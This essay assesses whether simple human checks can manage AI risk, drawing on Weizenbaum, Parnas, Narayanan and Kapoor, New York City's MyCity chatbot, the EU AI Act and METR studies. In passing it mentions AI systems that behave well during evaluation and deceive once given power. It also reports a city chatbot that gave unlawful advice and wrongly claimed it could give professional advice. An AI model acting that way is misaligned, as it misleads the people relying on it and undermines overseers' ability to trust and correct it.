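# Common sense as a safeguard against AI hype: simple checks, formal assurance and spending on capability

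## What the argument claims and who has made it

In debates about artificial intelligence, "common sense" usually means practical human judgement about what a system should and should not do. The people who exercise it buy, build or use AI, and they have no specialist proof or measurement to rely on. Some of them believe this judgement can manage most of the risk in using AI. They advise giving a system only the tasks that suit it, testing it, limiting what it can access, and having someone check its work. They usually aim this advice at AI hype, meaning claims about what AI does or will soon do that go beyond the evidence. Some add that money and attention would often do more good if spent on these precautions than on making models more capable.

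No founding text sets out the whole argument. Parts of it come from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1970s, the software engineers David Parnas (from 1985 onwards) and Bertrand Meyer, and more recently Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology". These writers would not all accept the combined version, and they disagree on the basic question of what justifies trusting a machine.

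### The argument written out

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Most of the harm from AI in use comes from ordinary mistakes. People give a system a job it cannot do, skip the trial, grant it more access than the job needs, or accept its output unread.
2. An ordinary competent organisation can catch most of those mistakes with simple checks, which are cheap precautions such as a trial on its own data, a backup or a second reader.
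3. The failures that get past simple checks are rare or mild enough that specialist assurance would seldom repay its cost.
4. Organisations and funders spend so much on capability, and so little on checks, that the next unit of money would do more good on checks.

Therefore people should manage AI chiefly by plain judgement, and should shift some spending from capability to checks.

Premises 1 and 2 make up the *prevention claim*, that simple checks would have stopped many AI failures. Premise 3 is the *sufficiency claim*, that simple checks are enough and formal assurance is seldom needed. Premise 4 is the *priority claim*. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as if it settled another.

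If an investigator collected a hundred AI failures and found that a short trial would have caught eighty of them, that would be good evidence for the prevention claim. It would leave the sufficiency claim open, because one of the remaining twenty may have done more harm than the other eighty combined, and because the collection would leave out systems that passed a trial and then went wrong without anyone noticing. Testing the priority claim requires comparing the harm that the next dollar spent on checking would avert with the benefit that the next dollar spent on capability would bring. The low price of simple checks supports that claim only up to a point, because if a firm can buy every useful check for a small sum, the first dollars do a great deal of good and the later ones very little.

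### Terms

*Capability* is the best a model can do on a task. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably a system performs, and how bad its failures are. A very capable model can still be unreliable, and a good part of AI hype consists of presenting capability as if it were reliability. The fair comparison for a new system is often a *baseline*, which is a simple method such as a short formula or whatever the organisation already does.

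An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. Agents make the question of access pressing. The relevant rule from computer security is *least privilege*, which gives a user or program only the access its task needs. Human review has a well-known weakness called *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

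The alternative to plain judgement is *formal assurance*, a documented, reviewable justification that a system is safe enough, built from proofs, measured failure rates or structured argument. One form is the *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Another is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a program meets its specification.

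The argument concerns the common sense of the people around the machine, but AI researchers have long used the phrase for something they want to build into machines. *AI with Common Sense* (Bauer, 2024) traces that use to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who in 1958 was willing to say a program had common sense if it could work out, unprompted, a broad enough range of what follows directly from what it knows and what people tell it. Since the 1980s, the Cyc project has been trying to write down everyday background knowledge in a form that a computer can reason from. Whether machines have this kind of common sense is a question about their capability.

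Bauer distinguishes eight meanings of the phrase. The one that fits here is the "quasi-rational" judgement call, which lies between intuition and formal analysis. Drawing on the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, he gives three situations in which formal analysis can't settle a question and someone has to use judgement: several models fit the problem and there is no formal way to choose between them, the data are too poor for the model, or no model exists. He also describes a trade-off that bears on the sufficiency claim. Intuitive judgements tend to scatter widely around the right answer, while formal analysis gives tightly grouped answers that can all be badly wrong. If that is right, neither method is safe by itself, and an organisation that replaces judgement with calculation changes the kind of error it is exposed to.

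Bauer's eight meanings of common sense also include a political appeal, which he calls an "empty signifier". His example is a speaker in the British parliament who asked, rhetorically, whether it was not common sense that Google should pay tax in the country. A listener who hesitates to agree looks unreasonable. Appeals to common sense about AI likewise have content only when the speaker says which checks they mean. A legislator who wants licences for large models and a rival who wants to forbid such licences can both call their bills common sense without naming a task, a test or a limit.

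### Weizenbaum: tasks that computers ought not to have

The earliest version of the argument is a moral one, made by Weizenbaum of MIT. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's remarks back into questions. It matched keywords and had no knowledge of the subjects its users talked about, but people still confided in it. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private. The episode made him a critic, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he concluded that, since nobody knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

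The "now" in that sentence suggests a limit that better technology might lift, but elsewhere in the book he went further. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on ELIZA and its successors, quotes him granting that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes get them right, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This is an objection to who decides, so it would stand even if a trial showed that the machine made no errors.

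McCarthy reviewed the book harshly and read it as saying, among other things, that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied having claimed this. He saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer might reach, though he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns because it would not have grown up as a human being does. He confirmed that one of his main points was that there are tasks computers should not do. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him making a similar point, that "however intelligent machines may be made to be", some acts of thought belong to humans. So advances in capability since 1976 don't refute him.

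Weizenbaum's rule for computer scientists, as Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls it, was "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". McCarthy had already agreed with that rule. They disagreed about whether there is work that people may properly do but machines may not, and psychotherapy was the test case. Weizenbaum thought that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as an object. McCarthy saw no objection if the treatment worked. Weizenbaum came closest to the common-sense view when he wrote that people do not need "expert" guidance on such questions.

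Weizenbaum's own record shows the difficulty. Stephen Downes reports that Weizenbaum offered two criteria for refusing a project: it ought to disgust any civilised person, or it has "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". He put automatic speech recognition under the second. Teaching slides from the University of St Andrews list his reasons, including that it might cost too much even for a large hospital and that governments might use it to monitor telephones, and then dismiss his verdict because the technology is now everywhere. He was wrong about the cost but right to worry about surveillance, and the spread of dictation software doesn't answer that worry. But his second criterion rules out too much, because the inventors of a general technology can hardly ever foresee all its side effects.

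ELIZA also poses a problem for the sufficiency claim, which rests safety on the judgement of ordinary people. Weizenbaum wrote afterwards that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

### Parnas: software that nobody can try out

In 1985 Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, because he believed that nobody could build trustworthy software for it. He objected as an engineer who had worked on military aircraft software for years and did not oppose defence research as such. He gave his reasons in the eight short essays of *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

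The central one begins with a difference between software and older engineering. A small change in the load on a bridge or an amplifier produces a small change in its behaviour, so continuous mathematics describes both well, and an engineer who keeps each part within its normal range can rule out surprises. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and changing one value can make it behave completely differently. Parnas explained that programs still become dependable because people try them under realistic conditions and fix the errors they find, often for years after release. He mentioned that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

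Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test a missile defence system, and a real battle would be over before anyone could step in, let alone correct the program. Supporters of the project replied that engineers already build dependable software for emergencies too dangerous to rehearse, and that a simulated attack can be harsher than a real one. That is a fair answer for emergencies whose physics doesn't change, but the designers of a missile defence system would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of the attack.

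Parnas was writing about a single weapons system, but his reasoning shows when simple checks can work. Trial, review and repair are enough when the trial resembles the real use and people can survive and learn from the first serious failure. If either condition is missing, the claim that simple checks are enough is no longer supported, however sensible the people involved are.

He had just as little hope that formal proof would help. The verified programs he had seen were well under 500 lines long. That limit dates from 1985, but his other objection applies to programs of any size: a proof shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a specification for this system that they had reason to believe was correct.

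Parnas's essays treat artificial intelligence as one more false hope. The AI programs of the day ran on heuristics, rules of thumb that programmers collected from human experts, adding a new rule whenever an old one failed. "One never knows when the program will fail," Parnas wrote. *Why Engineers Should Not Use Artificial Intelligence* (Parnas, 1988) called such methods "cut and try" and argued that conventional analysis could solve many of the same problems.

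Parnas was still making the case in 2017, in a column for Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* he observed that people can use rules of thumb safely because most of them will refuse when a rule would have them do something stupid, while a computer will follow the rule anyway. He concluded that a program needs a sounder basis than a person does, and wrote, "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works." He accepted the use of AI where a wrong answer does no harm.

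One of Parnas's stories shows how a skilled examiner can expose a program's weaknesses with a simple check and no formal proof. In 1967, a doctoral student had written a program that seemed to understand drawings and questions about them, and it performed well when the student demonstrated it. Parnas, one of the examiners, asked to try it himself, set out to make it fail, and broke it repeatedly. The student's supervisor, Herbert Simon, objected that "The system was not designed for antagonistic users."

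Other parts of the column have dated badly. It describes the recognition of distorted letters as an unsolved problem and presents neural networks as having little use beyond simple tasks. Some thirty years after Parnas resigned, Meyer praised the resignation as a model in a post for Communications of the ACM, and that post has dated too. Meyer's main example was a Russian sentence meaning "Natasha loves Alex", which Google's translator rendered as "Alex loves Natasha" because it followed word order and ignored the case endings. Current language models handle such sentences easily.

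Meyer's conclusion has held up better than his example. He was ready to endorse a petition he had received against autonomous weapons, but was astonished that its list of dangers did not include the weapons malfunctioning. In AI, he wrote, "the most menacing risk is stuff that does not work". This is an early form of the prevention claim, since people can often discover that something does not work before they rely on it. It does not help with systems that nearly always work, which are now the more common case.

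### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest modern statement of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which brought great changes but stayed under human control. Keeping control of AI, they argue, "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They think most of the risks and benefits arise when people deploy AI systems, not when they develop them.

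From there they reason that an organisation will want to see AI perform reliably in less important work before giving it control over anything important. Their example is a robot that someone sends to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. On this account, a machine that lacks common sense, in McCarthy's meaning, never gets to run a factory because people with common sense stop it first.

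This holds only if small jobs reveal the faults that would matter in large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the obvious exception, a system that behaves well during evaluation and badly once it has power, and they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it an engineering problem to work on during development and deployment, and they expect AI itself to help with detection. They may be right, but this solution relies on specialists, because the paperclip errand would not have exposed such a system.

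The argument also assumes that organisations test AI systems before deploying them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe three cases that cast doubt on this. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't expected users to have. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Each case is good evidence that a simple check would have helped, but also that large, competent organisations leave simple checks out. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the chatbot and the image generator were low-stakes products, and that where stakes are high, as with medical devices, regulators already slow adoption.

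Next they argue that the main defences belong outside the model. Someone who uses AI for phishing, which means sending fraudulent emails that trick people such as employees into giving up passwords, may ask it only for a persuasive message. The model cannot distinguish fraud from marketing, because the attacker's other steps make the request harmful. Training a model to refuse therefore either blocks honest users or fails to stop dishonest ones. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Giving the model more information about its users so that it could judge their intentions would breach the principle of least privilege and create a new store of private data to steal.

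Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor want already exists, including companies' financial controls and industry safety regulators. Engineers know how to build fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a harmless state, and circuit breakers, which halt it when it crosses a set threshold. Regulators introduced circuit breakers for stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010. Other existing safeguards include audits, monitoring and reversible actions. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect the reviewer to start approving actions without scrutiny, or the firm to lose out to a less careful competitor.

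This is a more qualified position than "simple checks are enough". Formal verification is on their list of useful tools. They want regulation wherever the market gives firms too little reason to be careful, and they leave military AI out of the analysis altogether. They also published a further essay on the subject in May 2026, which Narayanan and Kapoor list under the title *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

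The priority claim has the least precedent of the three. Parnas came close to it in the last of his 1985 essays, which answered colleagues who knew that the missile-defence software was impossible but wanted the funding to continue for the research. He thought the Pentagon was already spending more on software research than anyone could usefully spend, because the officials who awarded the funds could not judge what they were buying. That is an argument against waste, but it doesn't show that the money would have been better spent on checks. Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments to fund research on risks, training and AI literacy, but they do not compare the value of this spending with that of spending on capability. They also point out that defenders need powerful models, for instance to find flaws in software before attackers do, so some spending on capability also pays for checks.

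### Where the critics part

All of these writers distrust hype, but they would judge the same system differently. If a system had handled ten thousand cases correctly for reasons nobody could explain, Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would let it move up to somewhat more important work, with monitoring and a way to undo its mistakes. Weizenbaum would first ask whether the work was fit for a machine at all, and the ten thousand cases would not help him decide. Parnas would want to know how the system worked. Without an answer, he would count the long run of successes as part of the danger, because people would have come to depend on the system and might not notice when it failed.

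## Deciding which tasks an AI system should be given

The cheapest simple check is to ask, before buying or testing a system, whether AI should do the task at all. Weizenbaum wanted to decide this by the nature of the work. Most practical advice is to consider instead how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone would notice it, whether the damage could be undone, and who would be harmed.

City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes two uses of AI in New York City that carry very different risks. Residents can upload a photo to the city's 311 app, and Microsoft's AI matches it to a type of service request. A wrong match probably sends a complaint to the wrong queue, and a clerk can then move it to the right one. Another tool uses data about places and population groups to help the city choose child welfare cases for review. If that tool misses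 a child in danger, the mistake may go unnoticed until the child has been harmed.

In his 2017 column for Communications of the ACM, Parnas wrote that AI methods carry the least risk where people can accept "an incorrect result or no result at all", and that people should hesitate to use them where the response matters. He also described two situations in which a program can safely use rules of thumb. In the first, several answers would all be acceptable and the rule only picks among them. In the second, the rule speeds up a search that will always either find a solution or establish that none exists. A bad rule then wastes time but cannot produce a wrong answer.

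Parnas added that it is often wiser to change the task than to accept an unreliable method. His example is a research laboratory that tried to build a robot to fetch tools from a heap on an assembly line. Vision software at the time could not find the right tool, so the engineers had the workers hand each tool to the robot, which put it away and recorded where it was.

Checklists for buyers now include similar questions. In *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, written at the University of Michigan for public service organisations, Coyne (2026) suggests asking whether a simpler process or ordinary automation would do the job, and how else the organisation could spend the money. Her questions about failure cover how the organisation might suffer and how much disruption it will accept, but leave out the people it serves, who are often harmed by a public body's mistakes.

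### Putting numbers on the decision

Most of these questions fit into one inequality. An organisation should use the system if

benefit per case > error rate × share of errors uncaught × cost per uncaught error.

Suppose an AI system saves a firm $4 on each letter it answers and gets 1% of the letters wrong. Staff catch half of the errors before the letters are sent, so one letter in 200 goes out with a mistake. If a mistake costs $200, the expected loss is $1 a letter and the firm still gains $3. If a mistake costs $20,000, the expected loss is $100 a letter and the firm should not use the system for those letters, even though it is just as accurate. The break-even cost is $800 per mistake, so the firm only has to judge whether a typical mistake costs more or less than that.

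By the same inequality, the expensive letters would become worth automating if the model's error rate fell from 1% to 0.04%, a 25-fold reduction. The firm could instead keep its current model and catch 98% of the errors rather than half, but the wages of the people who catch them would have to come out of the $4.

This simple version assumes that the firm's present method makes no mistakes. If the clerks who now answer the letters let through as many errors of the same kind, the two expected losses cancel out and the firm should take the $4. The calculation also uses averages, which suits small losses that come up often. It doesn't suit a firm that would go bankrupt after one bad error, because thousands of small savings wouldn't make up for that. A model's errors also aren't always scattered as clerks' errors tend to be, because the model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks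 the same question.

A firm's decision also depends on who bears the loss. If customers bear all but $100 of each $20,000 mistake, the firm's own expected loss is 50 cents a letter, and it gains by going ahead. Legal duties of care exist partly to make firms take customers' losses into account.

### New York City's chatbot for businesses

New York City launched its chatbot in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to bring city services together on one website. The bot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024 reporters from two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, published the results of their questions to the bot. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it told them that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and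 that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of this is unlawful, apart from rare exceptions for landlords. A week after publication, Lincoln Daily News' *New York City defends AI chatbot* reported, the bot still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, although it had gone up to $16.

An owner who believed the wage figure would underpay a full-time worker by about $2,000 a year. Owners ask such questions because they don't know the rule, so they would seldom spot the error. Back pay can make up lost wages, but a family that a landlord turns away loses the flat. The losses fall on workers, tenants and owners, and hardly at all on the city. If each answer saved $4, each wrong wage answer led to a $2,000 loss and nobody caught the errors, using the bot would be justified only if it got fewer than one wage question in 500 wrong. Many other questions carry much less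 risk, which is a reason to let a bot answer questions on some topics and not others.

The city's commissioner for small business services, Kevin Kim, had raised the danger at a panel that same March, before the story came out. He cited an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds and said, "That can't happen to government." A contractor who had worked on the city's bot recalled that in every conversation with Kim's office the question was "How do we get to yes?" Kim was right that such an error would be serious, but by the time of the panel the bot had been answering the public for months.

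Mayor Eric Adams kept the city's chatbot online, saying that his team would fix its faults and that it needed real-world use to improve. His chief adviser compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that improved after its early days. The city posted a more prominent notice telling visitors to double-check every answer and not to treat any as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it said yes. If people had obeyed the notice, they would have caught a larger share of the errors, but a business owner who has to read the official page anyway gains little from asking a chatbot. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

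By late 2025, the agency in charge was claiming over 95% accuracy. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) gives a rate of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025, recalculated from the number of questions users had asked. The auditors also found that the bot could refuse a question and then answer it in detail when they repeated it. Some of its failures were refusals of this kind, on subjects such as rubbish collection and business licences. Under Parnas's rule, these are the tolerable failures. Anyone using the inequality should weigh them separately, since a refusal may mean the user has to make a phone call, while a confident false answer may lead to a fine.

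The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first report, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani presented the closure as a budget saving. Other AI systems stayed in use across the city government, and officials did not answer when City & State asked in July whether they had judged any of those systems inappropriate.

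### Uses that the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act takes some of these decisions away from buyers and developers by banning certain uses of AI in Article 5. The original eight banned uses include scoring people on social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, and inferring employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 raised the number to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The two new bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, concern sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

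A company can't escape the ban on social scoring by proving that its scores are accurate. In the terms of the inequality, legislators decided that the harm was too great for any saving to outweigh, or that nobody should try to price it. The new bans depend partly on the precautions around a system as well as on its purpose. Part of the prohibition covers providers who have not put "reasonable and adequate safety measures" in place, according to another law firm's note, Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

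Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans only uses that legislators agreed were bad enough to prohibit, and it would not have banned a chatbot like New York's. The Act also places duties on uses that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring. The July amendment postponed those duties by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

### When a more accurate model would not help

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that using machine learning to predict a person's future, so that an institution can make a decision about that person, should be presumed illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise. Examples are a score that helps a judge decide on bail and a hiring platform that predicts job performance. The team went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight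 important ones against seven objections. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case.

A more accurate model might weaken some of the objections, but others would hold even for a perfect one. The company Optum sold a tool that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs as a proxy for their medical needs. People who have trouble getting care cost less than their needs would suggest, so the tool would still miss some of the sickest patients even if it predicted costs perfectly. The error rate in the inequality has the same weakness, because it counts mistakes against whatever target the developer chose to predict.

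A correct prediction may also fail to show what to do. Wang and colleagues imagine a college that forecasts which students will drop out. The forecast may be right about both a student who is failing courses and one who is about to move to another city, but help with coursework would do little for the student who is moving. In their hospital example, an algorithm learned from past records that asthma patients were less likely than others to come back after discharge, because doctors had tended to put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that relied on this prediction to give asthma patients less care would take away the treatment that had kept them from coming back.

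People may also change their behavior in response to how they are scored. Wang and colleagues cite a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed when they were younger would have scored better, so the rule would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their health. People also need a way to contest decisions about themselves. A Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, often based on incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse. Institutions buy these systems to save staff time, but a proper appeal process requires staff time.

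Weizenbaum would have objected to such systems even if they worked, whereas Wang and colleagues argue that they fail by their developers' own standards. Defenders of these systems can reply that the alternatives are poor too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that bureaucratic rules can be crude. Other researchers had argued that many policy decisions need only a good forecast, as the decision to carry an umbrella does. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real policy problem of that kind. This is a good answer to the umbrella argument, but it doesn't show that unaided officials decide better. A judge without a risk score also sees arrests rather than crimes, and also has to guess how detention will affect a defendant. So the paper makes a stronger case for putting the burden of proof on developers than for keeping the old methods.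 *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes a similar approach, with a series of questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate.

### Disagreement about what is obvious

Choosing tasks by common sense works best if sensible people tend to agree. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, tested how much people agree. They collected 4,407 statements that somebody had treated as self-evident, from sources including proverbs, news articles and campaign emails. Each of 2,046 people recruited online rated 50 randomly chosen statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. About 23 people rated each statement.

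A statement's score combines consensus and awareness. Consensus is 2 × |p − ½|, where p is the share of people who agree, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Awareness is the share who correctly guess the majority view. The score is the square root of their product, so a statement needs both to score well. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) give examples from the same data in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. 89% of respondents agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, and all respondents expected most others to agree, so the statement scores about 0.88. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so that statement could not have scored above 0.38 even if all 21 had guessed the majority view correctly.

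Whiting and Watts also asked how many people share a whole set of beliefs. Since nobody could rate every statement, they trained a statistical model to fill in the missing answers and looked at a sample of 50 statements. According to Liu (2024), a set of seminar slides titled *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, about 8% of people gave the same answers on a quarter of the statements, and almost nobody did on half. The true overlap is probably smaller, according to the slides, partly because the model tended to overestimate agreement. Age, education and political leaning made little difference to how closely people matched the majority.

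The study was not designed to measure opinions about where to use AI, and many of its statements were slogans or proverbs, which invite disagreement. People may agree far more readily that a chatbot shouldn't prescribe chemotherapy. But plain facts about the physical world scored highest in the study, and claims about society scored low. Whether to let a machine screen tenants or choose which families to investigate is largely a question about society. In a Penn Today article republished by Knowledge at Wharton, Watts says that people often feel very strongly that something is common sense but "very often disagree with each other about what it says".

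In the dispute over MyCity, for example, Adams's adviser thought it obvious that new technology starts out rough, while Stoyanovich thought it obvious that a government should not release unproven software. If both sides had written down the harm a wrong answer would cause and who would suffer it, they might still have disagreed, but they would have known what they disagreed about.

### Costs that nobody knows

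Organisations often can't put values into the inequality. Wang and colleagues note that for most predictive systems there is no consensus on what counts as acceptable performance or on how to weigh false alarms against misses. In child welfare, a false alarm means a family is investigated needlessly and a miss means a child is abused, and there is no agreement on how much weight to give either. The break-even figure helps only when all the plausible values lie on the same side of it.

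The share of errors that go uncaught is even harder to estimate, because uncaught errors leave no record. In July and August 2025, people asked the MyCity chatbot more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The city agency divided the negative ratings by all the bot's responses and reported negative feedback of around 2.25%. The New York City Comptroller divided them by the number of ratings and got 71%. The agency's method treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, while the Comptroller's figure covers only the few who gave one. Neither figure shows how many business owners acted on a wrong answer. Before a trial, even the error rate is often a guess, and people are bad at guessing what AI can do.

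### Drift from minor uses to serious ones

The check also assumes that the task stays the same. Someone who approves a tool for one purpose has not judged its later uses, and people can put a general-purpose chatbot to a new use without buying or installing anything. New York City offices reported using ChatGPT in 2025 to draft emails, suggest interview questions and write social media copy. An employee who has found it useful for emails could also ask it whether a family qualifies for a benefit. An error would then be perhaps a hundred times as harmful, and months of good emails would not alert the employee to that increase.

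The city chose to extend the MyCity chatbot from business questions to the full range of 311 services in March 2025, a year after reporters had exposed its unlawful advice. Its users could now include parents asking about childcare and people asking about cash assistance, who may have less money and less access to advice than business owners.

An organisation can guard against drift by listing the tasks it has approved and repeating the four questions before adding another. New York City has part of such a system. Its agencies must report every year which algorithmic tools they used the previous year, so a tool may be used for a new task for many months before the city lists it. A law passed in 2025 also requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of these tools and handle complaints. The city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees and was supposed to open the office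 by June 2026, but in July City & State could find no sign that it existed.

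## How well people judge what AI can do

Anyone who puts an error rate into the inequality, or rules out a task as too hard for AI, relies on beliefs about what AI can do. Those beliefs only have to be roughly right, because many decisions are the same over a wide range of error rates. But researchers who have compared people's beliefs about AI with measurements have found both overestimates and underestimates large enough to reverse a decision.

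### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

The best-known example of overestimation comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers. They worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve, and had contributed to their project for five years on average. The developers listed jobs their projects needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

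The developers completed 246 jobs and took 19% longer on the ones where they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%, although both groups had read a detailed description of the trial.

These developers forecast fairly well how long each job would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and real times, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they misjudged the effect of the tool. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may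 have mistaken less effort for less time, though the trial could not establish whether they did. Becker and colleagues also found signs that AI helped least where developers knew the code best, and they warned against applying the result to small or unfamiliar projects.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, thought anyone still citing it three months later would be making a mistake. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less. Both margins of error include no effect (from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits). METR believes the real saving is larger, because the people who gained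 most from AI were avoiding the study. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

Later measurements also suggest that the tools have improved. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study compared the two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

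People may still overestimate how much AI helps them, even if it no longer slows them down. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

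A person can also judge their own gain from AI correctly but miss the problems it causes colleagues. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data that the software analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains.

### Forecasters who expected too little

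People forecasting AI progress have mostly underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks readers would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18.

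| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
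| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | Median AI researcher, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with hundreds of other open problems solved by October |

Todd was already bullish about AI. He had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and his FrontierMath forecast was higher than most. He gives two reasons for his errors. He did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose forecasts between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When a benchmark score grows by doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but most readers see it as two points of progress on a test that AI is failing.

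Todd chose which forecasts to score, and most of them are about benchmarks and revenue. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on national output or employment by now. His median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

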